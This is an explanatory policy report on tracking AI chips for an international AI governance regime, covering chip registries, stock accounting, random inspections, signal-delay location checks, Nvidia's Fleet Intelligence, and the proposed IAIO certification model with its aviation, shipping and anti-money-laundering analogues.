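# Tracking AI chips as an optional part of an international AI governance regime

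## What would be tracked, and why chips

Chip tracking means keeping a current record of where AI chips are and who holds them. AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models; Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known kind. Plans for an international AI regime, a set of rules on advanced AI that states agree on and hold one another to, differ on whether the regime should track inputs to AI such as chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than firms, and left the tracking of inputs optional. Others would make tracking compulsory, use it only to support national export controls, or not track chips at all.

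### Which inputs a regime could count

The usual list of inputs has three entries: algorithms, data and compute (computing capacity).

Algorithms are the worst candidate for tracking. An algorithm is a method, so it has no natural unit. Once its inventors publish it, or one of them takes it to a new employer, any number of people can have it at the same time, and the inventors still have it too. Data do have a unit, since developers measure training text in tokens (fragments of words). But copying a dataset leaves the original in place, and an inspector who found one copy would not know how many others existed. The same is true of a trained model, which is a file of numbers and is also an input for anyone who builds on it.

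A chip can be in only one place at a time, and whoever possesses it keeps everyone else from possessing it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls this excludability and lists it as one of four reasons for governing AI through compute. Another is detectability, because a large training run often needs thousands of chips in one cluster, and the cluster needs a lot of power. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. A whole data centre draws roughly twice what its chips do, so one with 10,000 chips would draw about 20 megawatts. The other two reasons are that a few firms dominate the supply chain and that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify.

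Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, accepts that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures. None of the three has an independent technical means of checking them. Both works can be right about whether compute is quantifiable, because the number of chips and the number of operations they perform are different quantities. An inspector can count the chips in a building by walking the aisles with a list of serial numbers, but it is much harder to establish how many operations those chips performed last spring. Chip tracking in the narrow sense needs only the number of chips.

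Power monitoring works better as a cross-check on a chip count than as a substitute for one. Utilities already meter electricity, and Ansari rates power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection, but power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

Two other physical inputs to AI chips could also be tracked. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and it is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines etch the finest patterns onto silicon. Each weighs 165 tons and would be hard to lose track of. A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would put AI chips under international monitoring. It is stricter about the sale of chipmaking equipment than about the sale of chips, because a chip is useful for a few years, while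 a factory can keep making chips long after its owner's country has left the treaty. A count of EUV machines puts an upper limit on how many chips can be made, but it doesn't help find where the chips went.

### From design to data centre

The supply chain starts with a few designers. According to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google shipped the second-largest volume, mostly chips it designed (TPUs) for its own data centres. Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller shares.

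Most designers have their chips made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. According to the notes to the draft treaty, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips (processors), and most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, the five-nanometre node, which probably only two or three plants can run. The five-nanometre detail will soon be out of date, as designers move to newer processes. TSMC depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for all its EUV machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and in late 2025 memory was perhaps the tightest limit on the industry's output.

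The memory makers ship to TSMC, which joins memory and processor into the finished package. The chips then go to firms that assemble them into servers, and the servers go to the companies that own and run data centres. The main exception is Huawei's chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

A chip registry would list each chip's unique identifier, owner and location. Packaging seems the natural point to make the first entry, because that step turns wafers and memory stacks into a recognisable AI chip. According to the treaty's notes, an inspector could tell an AI chip from a smartphone chip by its large memory and its specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The monitoring described in the notes would start a little earlier, with memory production and processor fabrication, and continue through packaging, testing and server assembly.

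Because only a few companies are involved in making and packaging AI chips, it is fairly easy to know how many are produced. After packaging, the chips go to assemblers, cloud companies and customers in many countries, and any of these may resell them. A registry that recorded only production would therefore start out accurate but gradually become less so as chips changed hands.

### How many chips there are, and who owns them

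The best public figures are outsiders' estimates. In the 18 November 2026 version of its overview, Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. No later world total seems to be available.

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI also converts its count into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would have the same total peak speed. By coincidence, this figure is also about 20 million. Not all of that capacity was running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in service by then, assuming a three-month delay between sale and operation. A six-month delay would lower the estimate to 12 million.

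These totals are already out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, and that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Those TPUs have the computing power of 2 million H100s, a tenth of what the world had bought by the end of 2025.

These estimates fall well short of a registry. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers sales from revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and press reports, because chipmakers do not consistently disclose what they sell. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. It leaves out smaller makers and does not subtract retired chips, though it argues that this correction would be small because most of the stock is so new. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, so a chip may count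 as sold while it is still in a server assembler's inventory.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

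Counting chips by location gives a different result. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had gone, and its page on the *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two figures for China cover different periods and use different methods, so the gap between them has no clear meaning. One is also based on the buyer's nationality and the other on the chips' destination, and a registry would need to record both.

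A chip registry might also need to record who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. The two companies own very little of that hardware and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, so a list of chip owners would not identify either as a leading AI developer.

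### From chips to training compute

Regulators care about the number of chips mainly because it limits the size of the models that the holder can train. The usual measure of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, and the sum is a short one:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves; the rest goes on waiting for memory, for other chips and for repairs. Take 10,000 chips at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, which is roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Let them run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

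10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is a serious model, though no longer a leading one. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the example cluster would cross that line in 29 days. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a comparable published case. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China* gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using 16,384 H100s at about 40% utilisation for 2,142 hours. Those hardware figures imply about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the calculation is perhaps accurate to within a third. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To match it in 90 days, the owner of the example cluster would need about 160,000 chips of the same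 kind.

The world stock is equivalent to 20 million H100s, so the 10,000 chips are 0.05% of it and even the 160,000 are less than 1%. A count could therefore be accurate to within 1% and still miss enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's. How large the error would be in practice is a separate question, but it should be judged against these percentages.

A chip count gives only an upper limit on training. By this calculation, 10,000 such chips can do at most about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, but their owner might use them for much less training, or none. The limit also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the same hardware could do about twice the work in 8-bit form. *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips explain about 40% of the growth in training runs,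 better chips about 27% and longer runs about 33%. A registry should therefore list the model of each chip, though it could not record the length of a run.

### Tracking, export control, customer checks and verification of use

People often confuse these four with one another, which causes much of the disagreement about tracking. Suppose a cloud company in Brazil buys the 10,000 chips from an American seller.

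Tracking means recording each AI chip's serial number, owner and location, such as a particular data center outside São Paulo, and having some way to notice if the chip leaves. Tracking does not itself permit or forbid anything.

Export controls determine whether the chips may go to Brazil. A licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on licences for AI chips. If the Brazilian company later ships the chips to a buyer in another country, that is a re-export, and American rules can apply even though the chips never pass through the United States again. The end use is what the final holder does with the goods. A government might approve chips for weather forecasting and refuse the same chips for weapons design. Ansari observes that the American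 controls assume an ability to check end use and end user after the sale, to detect diversion through third countries (the movement of a legally sold chip to a place or user for which it was not authorised), and to stop restricted parties from renting equivalent compute. The controls themselves do not provide any of these abilities. Tracking would help detect diversion but would not help stop restricted parties from renting compute.

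Rented chips stay where they are, so a developer on another continent can hire all 10,000 over a network and every entry in the registry will still be correct. Only the cloud company can know who the customer is. Customer checks, which proposals usually call "know your customer" after the rules that banks follow, would therefore require the company to verify the customer's identity, real owners and stated purpose. The obvious way to evade these checks is to split an order among several providers, each of which sees only a harmless fraction, so Ansari considers the difficulty to be coordination between providers rather than the checks themselves.

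None of this shows what the chips are computing. Verification of use means trying to find out, or letting the operator prove it without revealing trade secrets. It is the least mature of the four. According to Ansari, hardware that would count a chip's operations in a way the owner cannot falsify still needs research and development.

States can adopt some of these measures without the others. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 without any international registry, and a treaty could set up a registry without restricting anyone's purchases. Verification of use is the only measure that cannot work entirely on its own, because an inspector who checks every job in the declared data centres learns nothing about the chips in an undeclared one.

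## How a tracking system would work

This section follows one of the 10,000 chips that the Brazilian cloud company bought, from the factory to the scrapyard. No international registry of AI chips exists, so the steps described here are one possible design, and a real agreement could arrange them differently. Most of the work is ordinary inventory tracking, which becomes difficult only when someone involved has a reason to lie.

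### One chip's entries in the registry

The chip first needs an identifier that nobody can easily move to another chip. A printed serial number is cheap but easy to copy. A pair of cryptographic keys is more secure. The private key is a long secret number that should never leave the chip, and the public key is a matching number that anyone may know. The chip signs a message with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that chip. A registry would list both the serial number and the public key.

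The firm that packages the chip, usually TSMC, makes the first report, giving the chip's identifier, model and date. Each model uses a fixed number of memory stacks, so the registry's keeper can check the number of chips reported against a rough estimate from the memory makers' delivery records. Chips that fail testing need an entry too, because otherwise a firm could keep working chips out of the registry by claiming they had failed.

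The server assembler then confirms that the chip has arrived and reports which server it went into. Honest mistakes are likely at this stage, so a registry needs a procedure for correcting its entries. Even Nvidia's monitoring software, *Fleet Intelligence*, has shown duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips, an error its release notes list as fixed.

The seller and the buyer both report each sale. The seller lists the identifiers of the chips it shipped to Brazil, and the cloud company confirms them on arrival and gives the address of the data centre. Until then, the chips count as in transit and the seller remains responsible for them. If the confirmation is two months late, someone should investigate. A chip can disappear unnoticed in transit only if both parties lie or nobody compares their reports.

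If the company later moves the chip from São Paulo to Fortaleza, the owner stays the same and only one party reports the change. That entry is more likely to be late or false than a sale record, which two parties report. A rule could require the company to give notice before the move. A resale also has two parties, but the buyer may be a broker or a small firm that has never dealt with the registry. A bank or leasing company may own chips that a cloud company operates, so the registry needs separate fields for owner and operator.

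Repairs complicate tracking because the maker often keeps the faulty chip and sends back a different one. The registry has to link the two chips' records. Otherwise, a chip reported as faulty can be dropped from the registry and used elsewhere.

Falsely reporting a chip as retired may be the easiest way to hide it, since nobody expects further reports about a retired chip. The registry could require evidence, such as a licensed recycler's certificate listing each serial number, or an inspector who watches the owner destroy the chips. Without such evidence, the chips would stay on the owner's account.

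### Who keeps the record, and who may read it

A chipmaker or a national authority could keep the registry. A chipmaker knows which chips it made and who first bought them, but it earns money from sales that an accurate registry might prevent, and Nvidia's records would not cover chips from Google or Huawei. A national authority can require companies to report and can send inspectors to check. National registries would also suit the proposed IAIO, which could audit each state's registry without running one itself.

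With separate national registries, chips can go untracked when they move between countries. If Brazil records that 500 chips left for Portugal and Portugal has no record of their arrival, neither country can see the discrepancy from its own registry. An international body could compare the registries, but states may not want to hand over details of every data centre they have.

To keep its records private, each state could submit a hash in place of each chip's identifier. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same code, and working backwards from the code is impractical. The international body could then spot a chip that appeared in two countries, or in none, without reading the underlying entries. Serial numbers follow regular patterns, so someone could hash every possible number and look for matches. To prevent this, each chip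 would also need a long random number, which would be included in the hash and passed from seller to buyer.

Customer names, prices, exact addresses and the number of chips each company holds would have to stay confidential. A competitor could infer a company's plans from its deliveries, and a list of data-centre addresses would help a saboteur. National totals could be public. The registry doesn't need information about what the chips compute.

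### Adding up the stock

Stock accounting checks whether the entries agree with the chips on the floor:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − retirements = expected stock

An inspector then compares the expected stock with a physical count. Suppose the Brazilian company has this year:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---:|
| Opening stock, 1 January | 10,000 |
| New purchases received | +2,400 |
| Replacements for faulty chips received | +180 |
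| Sold | −500 |
| Sent away for repair | −200 |
| Retired | −150 |
| Expected stock, 31 December | 11,730 |
| Physical count | 11,690 |
| Unaccounted for | 40 |

The 40 missing chips are about 0.3% of the expected stock. They may have gone to a smuggler, or technicians may have sent some of them for repair without telling the accounts department. If the repair centre's records show that it received 225 chips from the company rather than 200, that explains 25 of the 40, and the inspector has 15 left to trace. Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium, but chips can be counted exactly, so an honest company with good records should be able to account for every chip.

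The inspector has to compare chip identifiers as well as totals, because a company could sell 40 of its newest chips without reporting the sale, replace them with 40 old ones it had never declared, and still have the right number.

Billing records provide another check. Ansari rates the records that cloud companies already keep, such as chip type and hours of use, as usable for monitoring today. A company that bills customers for 12,000 chips but declares only 11,000 would need to explain the discrepancy. This check doesn't cover companies that run chips on their own premises for their own purposes.

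Adding up recorded chips cannot reveal one that was never recorded, so the initial stock is the hardest figure to establish. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose locating chips once and then monitoring them continuously. Monitoring of new chips can begin at manufacture. For the millions already sold, a registry would depend on owners' declarations, which inspectors could compare with the makers' old sales records.

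Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so each site could be small. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a regime facing a well-resourced state might have to monitor even relatively small data centres. For example, 5,000 chips could contribute to a larger run.

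### Checking a random sample

An inspector would prefer to pick some entries from the registry at random and ask to see those chips, because counting all 11,730 would be slow and many sit under coolers inside servers that customers are paying to use.

Suppose 1% of the listed chips are missing. Each check then has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that 300 checks in a row all do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

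1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks an inspector needs depends mainly on the share of chips that are missing, and hardly at all on the size of the stock. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, the number is roughly three divided by that share. If 1% are missing, about 300 checks are enough, whether the stock is 20,000 chips or 20 million. If 0.1% are missing, the inspector needs about 3,000. For the Brazilian company, with 40 chips missing, the inspector would need to check about 850 of the 11,730.

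If 10,000 chips were missing worldwide, or 0.05% of the stock, about 6,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. That is a small number of checks, but they would be spread across every country in the regime.

The calculation assumes that every listed chip is equally likely to be checked and that the operator doesn't know in advance which ones will be. If the inspector chooses whole racks for convenience, and the missing chips all come from one rack, 300 checks are much less likely to reveal that any are missing. The inspector must also be able to tell when a chip is missing. A dead chip with a convincing label would pass a visual check, so it is safer to have each chip sign a message with its private key. Finally, inspectors must visit the sites at the same time or seal the equipment, so that the operator can't move chips to the next site before they arrive.

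Innocent record-keeping errors make diversion harder to identify. If 0.05% of chips had been diverted, 6,000 checks would find three gaps on average. If careless record-keeping affected another 0.1% of entries, the checks would find about six more. Inspectors would then have about nine gaps to investigate and could not tell at first which ones came from diversion. Accurate records are therefore valuable even where nobody suspects cheating, because they make each remaining gap more likely to indicate diversion.

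Scher and Thiergart judge that physical inspections could begin immediately, without new technology. Inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that no one removed declared chips between visits. The obstacle is that the host country has to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

Verifying a chip's location by signal delay would require fewer visits. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it. The server checks the signature against the public key in the registry and records how long the exchange took.

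Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go out and come back, so

distance ≤ 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. This is an upper bound because the common sources of error all delay the reply. Cables take detours, routers hold data in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the bound. A 10-millisecond reply over fibre could therefore come from a chip 50 km away on a congested line, but not from one 3,000 km away.

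A fast reply is therefore strong evidence of a chip's location, but a slow one shows very little. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip cannot be in Hainan or mainland China, which are more than 1,800 km away. Even a cautious verifier who assumed a signal speed of nearly 300 km per millisecond, which some radio links reach, could place the chip within 1,500 km of the server. A server in Hanoi, only about 140 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could easily use that up. Replies to several servers narrow the area, since the chip must be within the distance limit set by each reply.

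Public claims about accuracy are modest. Nvidia's version infers the country or region in which a chip is running, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025), which relays a Reuters report. This describes the software's purpose and is not a test result, and Nvidia does not appear to have published a measured error in kilometres. Country-level accuracy would be enough for many export rules, but it would not show whether a chip had been moved from its declared building to another in the same city.

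The private key matters because the delay measures only the distance to whatever device replied. If no key were required, any computer near the server could reply for a chip on another continent. The random number prevents the owner from preparing replies in advance. But Scher and Thiergart warn that if someone extracts the private key, a device in the approved country can produce valid signatures while the chip works elsewhere. They consider protecting this key the main security problem.

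The method has other weaknesses. A chip that doesn't reply may have been smuggled, but it may also be under maintenance or without power. Someone could interfere with the timing servers or the list of public keys. A successful reply covers only one moment, so the check has to run often. The method is still useful, especially against commercial smugglers with limited resources. Against a determined state, it works better for deciding where to send inspectors than for replacing them.

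### Hardware that would make the reply harder to fake

A chip can keep its key in a part that ordinary software cannot read. It is harder to protect the key from an attacker who has the chip in a laboratory and plenty of time. Scher and Thiergart expect that location checks would need better protection against tampering than current chips offer. Engineers could build the protected part into new chips or attach a second processor to existing ones.

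Ansari's taxonomy of hardware mechanisms describes three designs for counting a chip's operations, two of which could also help with tracking. One spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each requiring a valid licence before essential circuits will run. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Another places a single guard processor in a protective enclosure with the AI chip, where it handles all data going in and out. The third reuses performance counters that Nvidia's chips already have. Ansari considers these the weakest against an adversary because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

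Unlike a simple location check, a licence could disable a chip that doesn't respond. If a chip had to pass the check every few months to renew its licence, a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. But this would also let the registry switch chips off, so the fear of backdoors is much stronger for licences than for serial numbers.

Complete protection may be unnecessary. Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware, which shows signs of interference, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. This fits well with random inspection, which is as likely to catch an owner who has opened 1% of the enclosures as one who has lost 1% of the chips.

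Estimates of how long this would take differ. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough chips would have them after another 4 years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the guard processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Much of the difference comes from retrofitting, which avoids the wait for owners to replace their hardware. But someone would have to visit millions of chips and attach a device to each. The device would also have to be hard to remove, because once detached it would report its own location instead of the chip's.

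### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to these ideas in commercial use, though Nvidia built it mainly to help customers manage their hardware. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional software update that used signal delay to indicate which country a chip was in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted at the time that Nvidia had not formally confirmed this. In a post that month, Nvidia described an opt-in monitoring service and said its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

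Nvidia announced the general release of Fleet Intelligence on 11 May 2026. The customer installs an agent, a small background program, on each server. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and has published its source code. The agent collects data on power, temperature, utilisation, faults and software versions and streams them to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view them on a dashboard. The service is free and, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting.

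The agent collects far more data than a chip registry needs. Its utilisation and power data may reveal to a company's supplier how busy the company is. According to the agent's published documentation (2026), it can instead write its data to local files or send them to other compatible servers. In principle, a regulator could receive a reduced set of data directly from the owner.

The identity check is separate from the monitoring and runs daily or on demand. The agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia server then compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but it doesn't establish where the chip is. The check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so the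 service can monitor an H100 but cannot confirm its identity this way.

How the service establishes location is much less clear. In version 1.1, customers assigned machines to "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, so a zone showed only where the customer said a machine was. Since version 1.4.1, the agent has assigned zones automatically. Nvidia's release notes also mention a location field, but they don't specify whether its contents come from measured delays, an internet address or a customer-controlled setting, which would be very different kinds of evidence for an auditor.

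On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to the company's statement, quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". So the customer would present the evidence, perhaps as an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia, which the service has offered since version 1.5. Nvidia will also continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

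TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reported that Nvidia announced the requirement without giving a start date or a precise method for checking location during audits. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* added that Nvidia had disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. The requirement is company policy, unlike the legal duty to verify location that US lawmakers proposed in the Chip Security Act.

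Nvidia says that the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia had sold roughly 10 million AI chips by the end of 2025, so 100,000 would be about 1% of them, and a smaller share of the stock by November 2026. Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service alone. Installing the software is voluntary, and owners of smuggled chips presumably haven't done so.

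A more useful figure would be the share of each neocloud's chips that appear in Fleet Intelligence. If Nvidia and its distributors delivered 12,000 chips to a company in Malaysia and 11,400 appear, 600 are unaccounted for. This is stock accounting again, with software doing much of the counting. The gap would justify a visit only if the scheme were mandatory, because under a voluntary one the customer may simply not have installed the agent on those servers.

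A tracking service would also have to handle offline machines differently from how a maintenance tool does. Version 1.7 of Fleet Intelligence lets customers automatically remove machines that have been offline for a set period, though these still appear in inventory reports. This is convenient for someone maintaining a data centre, but an inspector would probably want to investigate those machines first.

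### The methods compared

The costs in this table are rough rankings rather than estimates in money.

| Method | What a good result proves | Cost | Readiness | Chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and stock accounting | The parties' records agree on who holds each listed chip | Low; mostly clerical work | Possible now, given a duty to report | Yes, once owners declare them |
| Random inspection | Few listed chips are missing on the day of the visit | High; staff, travel and access | Possible now | Yes |
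| Signal delay | The device with the chip's key was within a certain distance at that moment | Low per check, once servers and keys exist | Nvidia has reportedly demonstrated a version; resistance to a state is unproven | Only with a protected key or an added processor |
| Fleet Intelligence | A genuine Nvidia chip with unaltered firmware is reporting; strength of the location evidence unclear | Free to customers | General release in May 2026 | Monitoring on several generations; identity check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
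| Licences and tamper-evident hardware | Nobody has opened the enclosure, or the chip stops without renewal | High; new designs or retrofitting | Needs research and development | Perhaps, by retrofitting |

The last column would matter less with time. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If that continues, the accumulated total will double at about the same rate, and today's chips will make up only a sixteenth of the world's capacity after three years. A mechanism that every maker began installing now would therefore soon cover most of that capacity. But the chips sold by the end of 2025 alone have about 125 times the computing power needed to match Grok 4's training run in 90 days. As long as these older chips keep working, a regime will need declarations and inspectors to account for them.

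## The case for leaving tracking optional

A chip registry with stock accounting and inspectors would take a lot of work to set up, and Trager and colleagues designed an international regime that could start without one. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) borrows from three bodies that deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering. None of the three relies on an international count of aircraft, ships or money to get states to comply.

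### How the IAIO would work

The proposal begins with national regulators in the states that lead in AI. These states would license AI companies and make them liable for harm, help other states do the same, and agree on minimum standards for shared risks, mainly threats to public safety. Each state could keep its own rules on matters such as privacy, and the scheme would not cover military AI.

A group of states would then found the IAIO, which would audit governments rather than companies. In Brazil, for example, its auditors would check whether the law contains the agreed standards and whether the regulator can reliably enforce them. If so, the IAIO would certify Brazil. Brazilian companies would continue to answer to the Brazilian regulator, unless the government asked the IAIO to monitor them on its behalf.

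Certification would matter because members would make trade depend on it. Under the import condition, they would admit an AI product only if its supply chain ran entirely through certified states. If a company trained a model in an uncertified state and built it into accounting software, no member would allow the software on its market. Under the export condition, members would refuse to send chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states. A certificate would not entitle a state to chips, so the United States could still refuse to supply a certified rival.

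Trager, Kreps and Harack are less firm about the export condition than about the import ban. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, their short summary of the report, says that one of the standards "would" be a ban on imports from uncertified states, while another "could" be a ban on exporting chips to them. The full report's list of the regime's elements also marks the export condition as optional.

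*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes two levels of enforcement. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. In the strong version, the IAIO certifies a state only if it has written those restrictions into its own law.

### What is optional

Trager and colleagues compare the IAIO with three institutions that people often suggest as models for governing AI: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the physics laboratory CERN. Their table has seven columns, of which three matter here:

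| Institution | Monitoring | Enforcement | Tracking of key resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| IAIO | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| IPCC | No | No | No |
| CERN | No | No | No |

According to a note under the table, tracking AI inputs "could be part of the IAIO model but is optional". The table's comparison gives little support for making tracking optional. The IPCC and CERN don't check whether anyone obeys rules, so they have no reason to track anything. The only existing institution in the table that does monitor compliance also tracks materials. The aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies would be better evidence, but the table omits them because they resemble the IAIO.

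Elsewhere, the paper discusses tracking favorably. It suggests that the IAIO could record the location and ownership of AI hardware, much as the IAEA helps to track nuclear material, and could then judge much better whether a state was meeting the standards. A footnote adds that tracking all AI chips would strengthen the regime, though the subject is slightly outside the paper's scope. The executive summary of the August 2023 draft separately recommends exploring an ownership registry with unique hardware IDs to support future governance, but certification would not depend on it.

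The proposed standards for national regulators would also involve some chip counting. States would license large training runs (more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for example), the companies behind them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. The FLOP figure dates from 2023, and Grok 4's training run was about 500 times larger. To keep its licence, a data centre would have to account for all the data-centre-quality chips it bought from chipmakers. So even if the IAIO chose not to track chips itself, a state might have to collect chip records to qualify for certification.

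According to the paper, chain-of-custody records, which follow an item through every change of hands, are particularly useful to a regime when the item is fungible, meaning that certified and uncertified units are hard to tell apart. The paper's example is timber. A plank from a well-managed forest looks like any other, so the Forest Stewardship Council certifies each company that handles the wood.

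A customs officer can't tell from a piece of software where a company trained the AI model inside it, so the import condition also needs records, in this case about models. A regulator in a certified state would confirm that a company trained its model on the hardware it had declared. To do this, the regulator needs to know about the data centres in its own country, but not where the rest of the world's chips are.

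### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits how each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but leaves penalties to its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, these cover a country's ability to meet ICAO standards, not that of individual airlines. The FAA looks at eight elements, including the country's aviation law, technical staff and licensing system. A country gets a Category 1 rating if its oversight meets the standards and Category 2 if it doesn't.

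Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can prohibit airlines from operating in the United States if their country fails its assessment, but the usual penalty seems to be milder. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica after an assessment in October 2018, the country's airlines could continue existing services to the United States but could not start new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. That restriction still hurts an airline that wants to grow.

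Shipping works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states, and ports elsewhere can detain or turn away ships from states that fall short. But the audits are slow. They became compulsory in January 2016, and the IMO announced the end of the first cycle, which covered 168 states, or 94% of its members, in August 2026 (IMO, 2026). A state is normally audited every nine years (Shipping Australia, 2026). If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter kept growing at its current rate, it would double 12 times in that time. The IMO plans more continuous monitoring in its second cycle, from July 2027, and an AI body would need similar monitoring from the start.

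The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, is probably the closest model. Its evaluators check whether a state has the right laws and whether those laws achieve 11 defined outcomes. States with serious weaknesses go on public lists. A country on the FATF's *grey list* (2026) has committed to fixing its weaknesses by agreed dates, under closer monitoring. The FATF removed Algeria and Namibia from the list in June 2026 after successful visits to both countries (FATF, 2026). It relies on governments to make banks keep records and identify their customers, and checks whether the governments do so, without keeping a ledger of the world's money.

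The results look respectable. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, though they concede that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. They also report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain part of this improvement.

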